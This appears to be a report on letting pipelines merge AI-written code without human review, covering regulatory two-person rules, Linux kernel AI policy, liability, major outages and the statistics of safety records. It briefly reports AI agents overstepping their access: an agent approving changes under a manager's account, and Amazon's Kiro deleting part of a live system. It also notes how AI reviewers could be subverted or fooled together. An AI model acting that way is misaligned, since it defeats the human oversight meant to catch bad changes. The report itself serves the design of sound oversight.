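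The rule works only if the two approvals come from people who can each refuse. In the xz attack, the accounts "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" quite possibly belonged to the same attacker. At Bashi AI, the second name on a change was sometimes that of an agent using Manji's account. A reviewer who can't say no to a manager, or who approves without reading, adds little protection.

Two AI systems could partly serve the purpose of a two-person rule. If different people control them, an attacker who takes over one still can't merge a change with it alone. AI reviewers also can't be bribed or threatened, and they can examine all of a change that a person would skim. But one engineer often configures both systems and could merge anything by altering their instructions. An attacker may not even need control of either system, because language models tend to make the same errors, so a misleading change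 that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

A company that wanted to rely on two AI reviewers would therefore have to put different people in charge of them and require two people to approve any edit to the pipeline, its prompts or its list of trusted authors. These edits are far rarer than ordinary changes, so people would have time to read them closely. This arrangement would prevent one person from controlling the merge decision. It would protect much less against a clever hostile change from outside, and it wouldn't satisfy a rule that explicitly requires two people.

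### What the written rules require

SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, has the clearest two-person rule. Other rules cover safety or particular industries. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, including many industrial controllers. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, requires electricity companies to follow CIP-010. Card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow PCI DSS. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries published guidance on using AI in industrial control systems.

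| Text | What it asks for | Person, independent check or record |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA 1.2, source level 4 | Agreement of two trusted people before the merge | Two people |
| IEC 61508 | Authorised request, analysis of the change's effects, renewed verification, and a separate safety assessment | Independent person or body for the assessment, but not for every edit |
| DO-178C | Checks of the code against its requirements, by someone other than the developer for the most critical software | Independent check, which a qualified tool may perform |
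| NERC CIP-010-4 | Authorisation, documentation and a check that security controls still work | Authorisation and record |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Code review before release, and documented approval | Approval by an authorised party, and a second person if the code review is manual |
| Government guidance on AI in control systems | Human oversight of AI in the running system | Person, but only as advice |

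SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count towards the two trusted people required. When an engineer submits code that an AI wrote, the engineer counts as one and a colleague who reviews it counts as the other. If an agent submits the change under its own name, two people have to review it. A pipeline without human review can still meet SLSA's lower levels, which require a protected history and automatic controls but no second person.

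Both safety standards require more independence as the danger grows. Under IEC 61508, an independent person can assess a system at the lowest of four safety levels, but the highest level requires an independent organisation. Under DO-178C, software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence. Software whose failure would have major but not hazardous effects must meet 62, only 5 of them with independence.

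DO-178C comes closest to letting AI review replace a second person. It defines independent verification as work by somebody other than the developer, and accepts a tool that achieves the equivalent. But if nobody checks the tool's output, the team has to qualify the tool, which means specifying what it does and producing evidence that it does so reliably. Engineers have qualified test and analysis programs. Qualifying a language model would be very hard because it may find a fault on one run and miss it on the next, so a proof checker is a much better candidate.

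CIP-010 restricts automatic merging the least. An electricity company must authorise and document any change to the recorded configuration of its important systems, identify beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and confirm afterwards that they still work. For the systems with the highest potential impact, it must also test the change first where technically feasible. The standard doesn't require anyone to read the code. It also applies when the company installs a change, so a supplier could have merged that change months earlier without a reviewer.

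PCI DSS accepts automated code review. If a business reviews code manually, the reviewer must know how to review code securely and must not be the author, and management must approve the result. Either way, authorised parties must approve changes to live systems, and the business must keep a record of the approval. Assessors would probably expect those parties to be people, although the requirement concerns their authority and doesn't specify how closely they must examine the changes.

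The December 2025 guidance advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and not to let language models make safety decisions in industrial control systems. It mainly covers AI that helps run equipment, rather than AI that wrote the equipment's code earlier, and it doesn't set a rule for merging AI-written changes.

Of these texts, only SLSA requires a second person at the merge. The others apply when a company certifies, releases or installs the software. A team could therefore let a pipeline merge changes all month and have people approve the release at the end. That might well comply with the other texts, but the approvers would have to review hundreds of changes at once, and reviewers do worse on large changes than on small ones. Meta is more cautious and keeps financially regulated code out of RADAR.

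### How the kernel's rules moved

The Linux kernel project makes its own rules, and none of these texts governs it. In the summer of 2025 its developers learned that Sasha Levin had used a language model to write a patch, which surprised even the maintainer who had accepted it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports the argument that followed. David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their code and would pass a reviewer's questions to the tool. Al Viro insisted that for any patch "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". In response to concerns about responsibility, Levin said that people, not AI, send patches, so whoever sends a patch must answer for it.

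The maintainers' summit in December 2025 largely adopted that position. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports a consensus that human accountability was not negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The resulting document, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. A human submitter must review all AI-generated code, add that line and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must never send anything itself.

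These rules guarantee that one person, the submitter, reads the change, but the submitter is not independent of it. The independent reader is the maintainer who decides whether to merge it. A pipeline that replaced the maintainer could comply with all of the document's rules on AI-generated code and still merge kernel changes that no second person had read.

In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman further restricted AI in the staging tree, an area of unfinished drivers where newcomers learn to contribute. He now rejects AI-generated patches there unless they fix a real security problem and the sender has tested them on the hardware concerned, according to Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*. He said that at least a third of the security findings from language models were wrong or harmful, but his main reason was that using AI to clean up easy code defeats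 the staging tree's purpose of teaching people.

The project then relaxed its disclosure rule at the summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, where maintainers decided to drop the "Assisted-by" tag, which recorded the use of AI in a patch's permanent description. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds's view that contributors should simply "understand what they are doing", whatever tools they use. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN.net's report that contributors should put this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches.

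LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the code. This objection is fair for honest mistakes. Kees Cook similarly argued in 2025 that tags would help developers find every patch from one faulty tool, and that cover letters are harder to search. But the tag did almost nothing against attackers, who would have left it out. Mark Brown had also expected some contributors to use AI without saying so, whatever the rules were.

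An author who understands the code may still need a second reviewer. Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds, its creator. Days after the summit, he posted his first AI-assisted kernel patches. He had directed Claude Code, which wrote the implementation and the tests and reviewed the code. Other reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations.

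### Who answers for a change that nobody approved

In the kernel, the person who signed off a patch and the maintainer who merged it can both be asked to explain it. When a pipeline merges a change that an agent wrote, no individual has decided to merge it. According to Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM, it is not settled whether the engineers who designed the process, the provider of the AI model or the company that sold the product would be liable if an access-control system failed because of such a change. The article also notes that the standard contract terms limiting a seller's liability are the same as when people read the code. A customer who learns that the software passed a satisfaction score can't judge whether the score was high enough, because there is no industry standard for such scores. Insurers also have no category for software produced this way.

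Some of the people harmed could seek compensation from a company under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Consumers who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data have to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless, so it makes no difference whether a person or a pipeline approved the change. The directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who maintains part of the kernel would not be liable, but a manufacturer that builds the kernel into a product could be. A factory's claim for income lost in a blackout would fall outside the directive and depend on contracts and ordinary negligence law. In a negligence case, a court might well ask why a supplier had dropped a review that its competitors still performed.

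Answering for a change includes explaining what went wrong, repairing it and stopping it from happening again, as well as paying compensation. A company could name one engineer as the owner of each pipeline, but that engineer couldn't inspect 25,000 changes a day, RADAR's peak. Blaming the engineer for every bad merge without giving them the power to prevent one would make them a scapegoat without making the software safer.

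An owner can fairly answer for the decisions people still make: which changes qualify, which checks they must pass and when the pipeline must stop. To do so, the owner needs the authority to switch off automatic merging without asking the managers who benefit from its speed. The pipeline must save the evidence for each merge, including the model's version and instructions and the result of every check, in a log that neither the agents nor the owner can alter. Each component also needs a named engineer who understands it well enough to answer Viro's active questioning when a change to it fails.

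## How fast changes can go out in tightly coupled systems

Being able to switch off automatic merging helps only if an engineer has time to notice that something is wrong. In some systems a failure spreads within minutes, before anybody understands it. The sociologist Charles Perrow described such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other dangerous technologies. A team that follows Perrow's argument has to consider how far and how fast a fault would spread, as well as how likely each change is to contain one.

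### Perrow's account of accidents

Perrow sorted systems by two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. It has tight coupling if each step follows quickly from the last, with so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
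| Simple interactions | Most factories | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the backup pumps' valves closed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

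Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from a system's design, not because they are frequent. He argued that no amount of care can rule them out in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Extra safety devices help less than one might expect, since they can also interact with the system's other parts.

A large cloud service fits this description well. Thousands of programs depend on one another, nobody understands them all, and requests pass between them in milliseconds. But software differs from a power plant in two important ways. Spare servers give little protection because servers running the same program all have the same defects, whereas a plant's pumps rarely break at the same moment. Engineers can also separate two programs, or restore an earlier version, far more cheaply than anyone can rebuild a reactor.

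Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst can easily decide after an accident that the system had plenty of both. Todd La Porte and other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had run for years with very few serious accidents, and credited this record to constant training and overlapping checks. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for finding the routes by which a failure could spread than for predicting how often one will, and a team can't use it to work out how many changes a day are safe.

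### The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft 365 is a package of email, chat and office programs that many businesses and government agencies depend on. Users' requests first reach gateway servers, which pass them to the right service. In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway software to fix an earlier problem, but the update contained a latent defect. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without visible harm.

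Under heavy load, the defect made processes on a server wait for the same lock, which used up processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. The update passed Microsoft's load tests because the company had run them mainly on weaker machines, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

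Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three ordinary conditions that coincided on 12 November: planned maintenance that reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from the chat program Teams to the gateways used for email, and the busiest hours in North America. According to the report, the servers would have coped with all three at once without the defect. The preliminary report, five days earlier, had attributed the loss of capacity, nearly 14% of the servers, to an unrelated issue.

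Suppose, for example, that 100 gateway servers share 6,800 requests a second, and the defect freezes any server that receives more than 90 a second. These numbers are invented. Maintenance removes 14 servers, Teams adds 10% to the traffic, and the busy hours add another 5%.

| Conditions at the same time | Requests per server each second |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Teams traffic and busy hours | 79 |
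| Maintenance and busy hours | 83 |
| Maintenance and Teams traffic | 87 |
| All three | 91 |

It takes all three conditions to freeze a server. When the first server freezes, the other 85 receive 92 requests each, and every further failure makes the next one more likely.

The real gateways failed this way. Microsoft's traffic system moved requests from frozen servers to healthy ones, as its designers intended, and those froze in turn. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding. Microsoft had left gaps between groups of servers in different regions to contain such failures, but these didn't hold because of a separate fault. Engineers needed about three hours from the first alert to work out that total traffic hadn't risen and that the remaining servers were taking on the load of the missing ones.

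Restarted servers soon failed under the backlog of requests. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the usual tools for undoing a change were "unable to quickly revert" one that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behavior. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) puts the end of the disruption at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, almost 24 hours after it began.

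This is close to what Perrow described, including the safety device that made things worse. The comparison fits because the defect alone had done nothing since July, and the redistribution of traffic turned a few frozen servers into a worldwide failure, though a strict reader might object that one defective component caused the outage and that repairing it ended the danger.

The July tests had the right purpose but were run on the wrong machines. A reviewer might have questioned the lock, but would have needed to know how it behaved on many-core servers under heavy traffic to see the danger. Microsoft's staged rollout, which updated a few servers first and then more, was unlikely to reveal this kind of failure. When only a few servers have a defective update, the others can absorb their traffic if they freeze, so the failure can't spread everywhere until the update has.

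Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so the outage isn't evidence against automatic merging. It also gives little support to requiring human review, because Microsoft's existing safeguards, whatever human review they included, didn't stop the defect.

### Other outages that month

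The US air traffic control system failed on 13 November and grounded flights nationwide for several hours. Online banking at JPMorgan Chase failed on 16 November, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down on 17 November. Kuo (2026) notes in *Patch Me If You Can* that companies and agencies gave ordinary explanations for the month's failures, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release.

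Another explanation, from some people close to Congress, was that AI models had been finding security flaws much faster than before and organisations were rushing to install patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches for such flaws were linked to the NSA outage and to "banking outages". The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. Its account relied on three anonymous sources, according to McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*. A congressional official quoted by Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

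This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The spokesperson and the newspaper may have relied on the same briefings, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that JPMorgan blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises and said the problem was the bank's alone. A bad patch could have introduced that bug, but the bank didn't say so. It said other banks had been slow only in transactions with Chase, which would make this one banking outage rather than several.

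*AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee there was no evidence of a link between the outages. The main US bank regulator called JPMorgan's outage an isolated incident but planned a thorough investigation.

Microsoft is the only operator that has publicly explained its outage in detail. No published explanation attributes any of the month's failures to an AI-written change merged without human review. If Warner's spokesperson is right, AI found the flaws, but it is still unclear who or what wrote the repairs and how carefully anyone checked them. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves such a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That would be a failure of human approval, but Shah was speaking generally and did not claim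 to have investigated any of the outages.

In a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools, 81% of 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies said that their organisation had suffered an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The figure has no comparison with incidents linked to code that people wrote, so it does not show whether AI-written code is riskier. A large company that writes much of its code with AI would have such incidents even if that code were safer than human code.

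### When the automation itself fails

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage in October 2025 that began in a program meant to keep DynamoDB available. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it by looking up its name in a directory, which gives them the network addresses of working machines. One automatic process wrote plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another process applied the newest plan to the directory, so that if one copy failed, the others could continue.

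On 19 October one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a second copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then replaced that plan with its old one. During a routine clean-up, the second copy deleted the old plan because it was out of date. This left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. The automation couldn't repair the directory, so engineers had to do it by hand.

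Amazon restored access to the database in less than three hours, but the whole outage lasted about fourteen. Meanwhile, the system that manages AWS's virtual machines had lost contact with many of its physical servers. When it tried to reconnect to them all at once, tasks timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Amazon switched off the directory automation worldwide while it fixed the defect.

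An automated merge pipeline can also merge a change based on outdated test results. Suppose one change renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name. Each passes its tests against the same earlier version of the shared code, but the program breaks if the pipeline merges both. Many teams prevent this with a merge queue, which retests each change on top of the ones ahead of it, though this catches only conflicts that the tests can detect.

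News reports in early 2026 linked AI more directly to failures at Amazon, but the company disputed them. In February, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a running system, causing a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon said the failure affected one cost-reporting service in one region, blamed an employee's overly broad access rights rather than AI, and said it now required peer review for access to live systems. In March, the newspaper reported that after a series of incidents in its online shop, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code.

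### How changes pile up

Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause a failure together. A release of *n* changes contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, which is 45 pairs for 10 changes and 4,950 for 100. Suppose each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure that neither change would cause alone. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.4% for the smaller release and 39% for the larger one.

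Most pairs of changes touch unrelated parts of a program and can't interact. The chance that two changes will interact depends on coupling, or how much the parts they touch share. Two changes that use the same lock, database or network gateway are more likely to interact than changes to two separate web pages.

Splitting the 100 changes into 10 releases leaves the same number of pairs, because all 100 changes end up running together. The main benefit is that failures are easier to diagnose. If a service breaks just after a release of 10 changes, engineers have 10 new changes to check instead of 100. If a single change is at fault, they can find it in at most four trials instead of seven by repeatedly undoing half of the remaining candidates.

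A latent defect removes this advantage. If it stays hidden for 100 days and 50 changes merge daily, 5,000 later changes may follow it. Reverting to the last version without the defect would remove all 5,000, including fixes for security flaws that attackers now know about. Engineers could instead remove only the faulty change, but some later ones may depend on it. If 1 in 100 do, engineers would have 50 changes to check during an outage. At Meta's peak rate of 25,000 automated reviews a day, up to 2.5 million changes could accumulate in 100 days.

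AI can make recovery harder simply by increasing the number of changes, even if its code is no worse than human code. Human review has limited how quickly changes build up, though only by accident, so a team that removes it has to choose a safe rate itself.

### The case for faster patching

Delay is dangerous too. In the slides *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, the senior kernel maintainer, puts the average time between a flaw becoming public and attackers using it at 63 days in 2018, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. A negative number means that attacks begin, on average, before the flaw is public. The slides include no source for these figures, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower the average a lot. Still, if the trend is even roughly right, a company that takes a month to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that time.

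The number of patches has also grown. Kitson cites figures from the security company Qualys showing that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Satya Nadella at DealBook* that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that bugs found by AI would lead to more outages.

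Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, accepts that hurried patches can break things but thinks companies should install them anyway. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

The Linux kernel offers some support for that hope. In November Alexei Starovoitov said that developers were now fixing bugs in BPF faster than people reported new ones. Linuxiac reports that Linus Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point, but that the balance might be starting to shift. Faster repair doesn't always require removing human approval, and nothing in Torvalds's announcement suggested that the AI-assisted fixes had skipped the usual review by maintainers.

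The time saved by skipping review may also be small compared with the time a patch takes to reach every machine. At Vercel, the median low-risk change merged 1.8 hours sooner without a reviewer. At Microsoft, an urgent fix in another incident took up to six days to reach all servers, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft declares Code Red after Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The two companies are very different, and review can also be slow, since an overloaded kernel maintainer may take weeks to answer. An operator that wants to close security holes sooner should therefore first measure where the delay occurs.

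How quickly to release a patch also depends on the flaw it fixes. Suppose each day of waiting gives attackers a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £50 million of damage, an expected cost of £50,000. One more day of testing reduces the chance that the patch causes a £10 million outage from 1% to 0.8%, which saves an expected £20,000, so the operator should release the patch without the extra testing. If the daily chance of an attack is only 1 in 10,000, waiting costs £5,000 and the extra day of testing is worthwhile.

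The second case is probably much more common. Kitson also cites figures from the security company VulnCheck, according to which attackers had used just over 1,300 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly documented in 2026. An operator can't know in advance which vulnerabilities attackers will use, but it can give priority to those already under attack and to machines that strangers can reach over the internet. Rushing every patch through would expose the service to thousands of hurried changes for the sake of the few vulnerabilities that attackers use.

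Supporters of frequent releases also cite *Accelerate* (2018), in which Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim surveyed thousands of software workers and found that teams which released more often also recovered faster and had fewer failed changes. This doesn't show that releasing more often makes a weak team safer, because good tests and well-separated programs make frequent releases easier and failures rarer. But holding changes back for months is also risky, because it produces large releases, in which faults are hardest to find.

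### Safeguards after the merge

A staged rollout is best at catching faults that appear quickly on any machine. If a fault appears only under a condition that occurs at random on about one day in 100, a five-day rollout has about a 5% chance of including such a day. A longer rollout raises that chance but also delays every repair.

The rollout system can also have defects. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's report on a 2020 failure. Changes were supposed to pass through five groups of machines over several days, starting with one that held no customer data. A latent defect made the system misread its instructions and send a change to all five groups at once.

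Teams sometimes skip staged rollout for a type of update that seems harmless or urgent. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers' Windows computers all at once. The company normally staged new versions of its program but not these files. About 8.5 million computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file. Staff had to repair those computers one by one.

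Automatic rollback restores the previous version when measurements such as the error rate get worse. It is fast when a new change causes a visible fault, but if the fault appears months later, as it did at Microsoft, the previous version may have the same defect. Even a simple rollback can take hours in a large system. On 29 October 2025 a mistaken configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to Microsoft's cloud. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Microsoft blocked further changes and began restoring the last good configuration at 17:40 UTC, but the outage lasted until after midnight. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's users, explains that the recovery was deliberately gradual so that returning traffic wouldn't overload the system.

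Engineers can't undo some changes by restoring the old code. Suppose a bank's new software converts a million account records to a new format and deletes the originals. The old software can't read the new records, and a backup from before the change lacks every payment made since. Engineers can reduce the danger by writing both formats for a few weeks and deleting the old one only when they are sure the new one works. Restoring the old code also can't recover money that the software has already sent to the wrong people.

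Limits on the rate of change give people time to notice trouble. A team can cap the number of merges a day, as Meta does for each of its agents' runbooks, or stop routine merges after a set number of failures. A cap can backfire if delayed changes accumulate and then go out together, because 100 changes contain 4,950 pairs that could interact. Engineers also tend to make exceptions for security patches, which people write and test under the most pressure. An emergency route is necessary, but a team could restrict it to flaws under active attack and still require at least a short first stage on real machines.

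Operators can loosen the coupling by running separate copies of a service in different regions, changing one copy at a time and preventing a failing copy from passing its work to the others. Parts shared between regions weaken this isolation. Some of AWS's worldwide functions depended on its Northern Virginia region, so the DynamoDB failure there also affected customers elsewhere. *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, by Hicks and Collins, describes a Microsoft 365 outage on 2 April in which a local fault disrupted the service worldwide.

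Isolation also means accepting a smaller failure to prevent a larger one. In the example with 86 working gateways, each could refuse any request beyond 90 a second. Together they would serve 7,740 of the 7,854 requests and refuse 114, about 1.5%. Users would see some errors, but no server would freeze. Choosing the limit is difficult, because engineers who don't know about the defect might set it at 150. They can find a safer limit only by loading the type of server used in production until it fails.

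Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to all these safeguards. Messageware, a software vendor, describes a Microsoft 365 outage in which a safety check failed because a bug elsewhere in the automation had corrupted its input. Teams therefore need to test their safeguards as well as their changes, by deliberately rolling back a healthy release or cutting off a region at a quiet time.

Physical equipment is the hardest case, because its operators may be unable to undo a change remotely. Firmware is the software stored inside a device, such as a protective relay in a substation. If a firmware update leaves the relay unable to start or connect to the network, a technician has to visit the substation. Ten crews that can each visit four substations a day would need 50 working days to repair 2,000. Newer devices often keep the old firmware in a second area of memory and return to it if the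 new version doesn't start. That won't help if the new version starts normally but responds incorrectly to a short circuit, and some devices block older firmware to stop attackers from reinstalling versions with known flaws.

A manufacturer could still let a pipeline merge changes to such firmware if no change reaches a device in the field without a separate decision to release it. The checks before that release have to provide most of the protection that a website gets from staged rollout and rollback. An operator can install the new version on a few relays first, but months may pass without a short circuit near any of them to test it.

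## How long a safety record would have to be

Months without an incident give an operator some reason to trust an automated merge pipeline. The strength of this evidence depends on how many changes were merged in that time and how long each has been in service. A large company can collect enough evidence about ordinary incidents in weeks, but no realistic record is long enough to do the same for the rarest and most damaging failures.

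### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a merged change causes an incident. If changes are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean record unlikely, so the useful value is the *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit, because a pipeline with a higher incident rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

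Showing that the incident rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 merges without an incident. A pipeline that merges 10,000 changes a day reaches that number in 30 days, but at that volume a rate of 1 in 100,000 still means one incident every ten days on average. A bank that merges 50 changes a day would need more than 16 years to collect the same evidence.

Published records look weaker by this measure. Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes without a revert give an upper limit of 0.45% on the revert rate, slightly above the 0.39% rate for low-risk changes that people did review. At Meta, a runbook limited to 10 changes a day can merge at most 600 in its 60-day qualifying period. If none causes an incident, the upper limit is 1 in 200, which is higher than the company's average of about 1 in 500. A runbook that merges 2,000 a day can bring the limit down to 1 in 40,000 in the same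 period. Adams and colleagues say that Meta also requires a minimum number of merged changes, but don't give the number.

A single incident raises the requirement from 300,000 merges to about 474,000. After fixing the cause, a team may want to discard the old record and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule from 1997, which keeps the whole record, including the failure, and assumes the repair made no difference. In the paper's example, software that would have needed 4,602 clean runs needs 9,229 in total after one failure.

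### What a clean record can miss

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report none, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to software pipelines that merge AI-written changes without human review. A team that rarely investigates small failures will have a cleaner record than one that investigates them all.

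The length of follow-up matters because some defects take months to surface, as Microsoft's gateway defect did. Suppose that 1 merged change in 20,000 contains a fault that has no effect for 100 days. By day 30, a pipeline that merges 10,000 changes a day will have merged about 15 of these faults, and its record will still be perfect. A team can correct for this by counting a change only after it has been in service for a fixed period, but that period has to include the conditions that would expose the fault, such as a year-end peak in payments.

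The rule of three also treats every merge as an independent trial. Many of a runbook's edits are nearly identical, so if one is wrong, most of the others probably are too. If 300,000 merges came from 300 runbooks that each made the same edit 1,000 times, they would be closer to 300 trials than to 300,000. The upper limit on the chance that the next runbook is faulty would then be 1 in 100.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated how an assessor's confidence changes when they suspect that one success makes another more likely. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, confidence rises with the first failure-free trials but eventually falls as more accumulate, because a very long run without failure starts to suggest that the trials were all easy or that the test oracle is missing failures. Similarly, a million clean merges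 that only tidied imports would be weak evidence of how a pipeline handles a change to the kernel's locks.

Teams also replace their AI models every few months, and a safety record applies only to the pipeline that produced it. In four months, the bank with 50 changes a day would merge about 6,000, enough to establish an upper limit of 1 in 2,000. It would then have to start a new record with the next model.

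Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful if the new model is probably better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much of it an assessor can keep. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one can claim only the old system's failure rate. If the assessor is 90% certain, there could still be a 10% chance that the new system always fails. In that worst case, the expected failure rate is just over 10%, and only tests of the new system can bring it down.

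In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the less extreme example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean trials in winter could replace about 120 in summer. The car's software stayed the same, so a pipeline with a new model might deserve even less credit for its past record.

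### Why the average incident rate is the wrong target

Rare disasters can account for most of a pipeline's expected loss without visibly affecting its incident rate. The table describes a hypothetical cloud platform whose pipeline merges a million changes a year.

| Incident | Chance per change | Cost of each | Expected number a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fault | 1 in 10,000 | £5,000 | 100 | £0.5 million |
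| Regional outage | 1 in 200,000 | £500,000 | 5 | £2.5 million |
| Loss of the whole platform | 1 in 20 million | £1 billion | 0.05 | £50 million |

Only about 1 in 2,100 incidents is a loss of the whole platform, but these incidents account for 94% of the expected loss. The pipeline has a 95% chance of running for a year without one, and about a 61% chance of running for ten years. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of such a loss is no higher than 1 in 20 million per merge would take 60 million merges without one, or 60 years.

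If a new pipeline halved the first two kinds of incident and doubled the third, managers would see incidents fall from about 105 a year to 53. They would probably consider this an improvement, even though the expected loss would have risen from £53 million to £101.5 million.

Limiting the damage can help more than collecting a longer record. If separate regions kept the worst failure from costing more than £50 million, the last row's expected loss would fall from £50 million a year to £2.5 million, even if failures were just as frequent.

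### One failure in a billion hours

Rules for airliners call for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show in advance that software met such a target.

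If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one computer.

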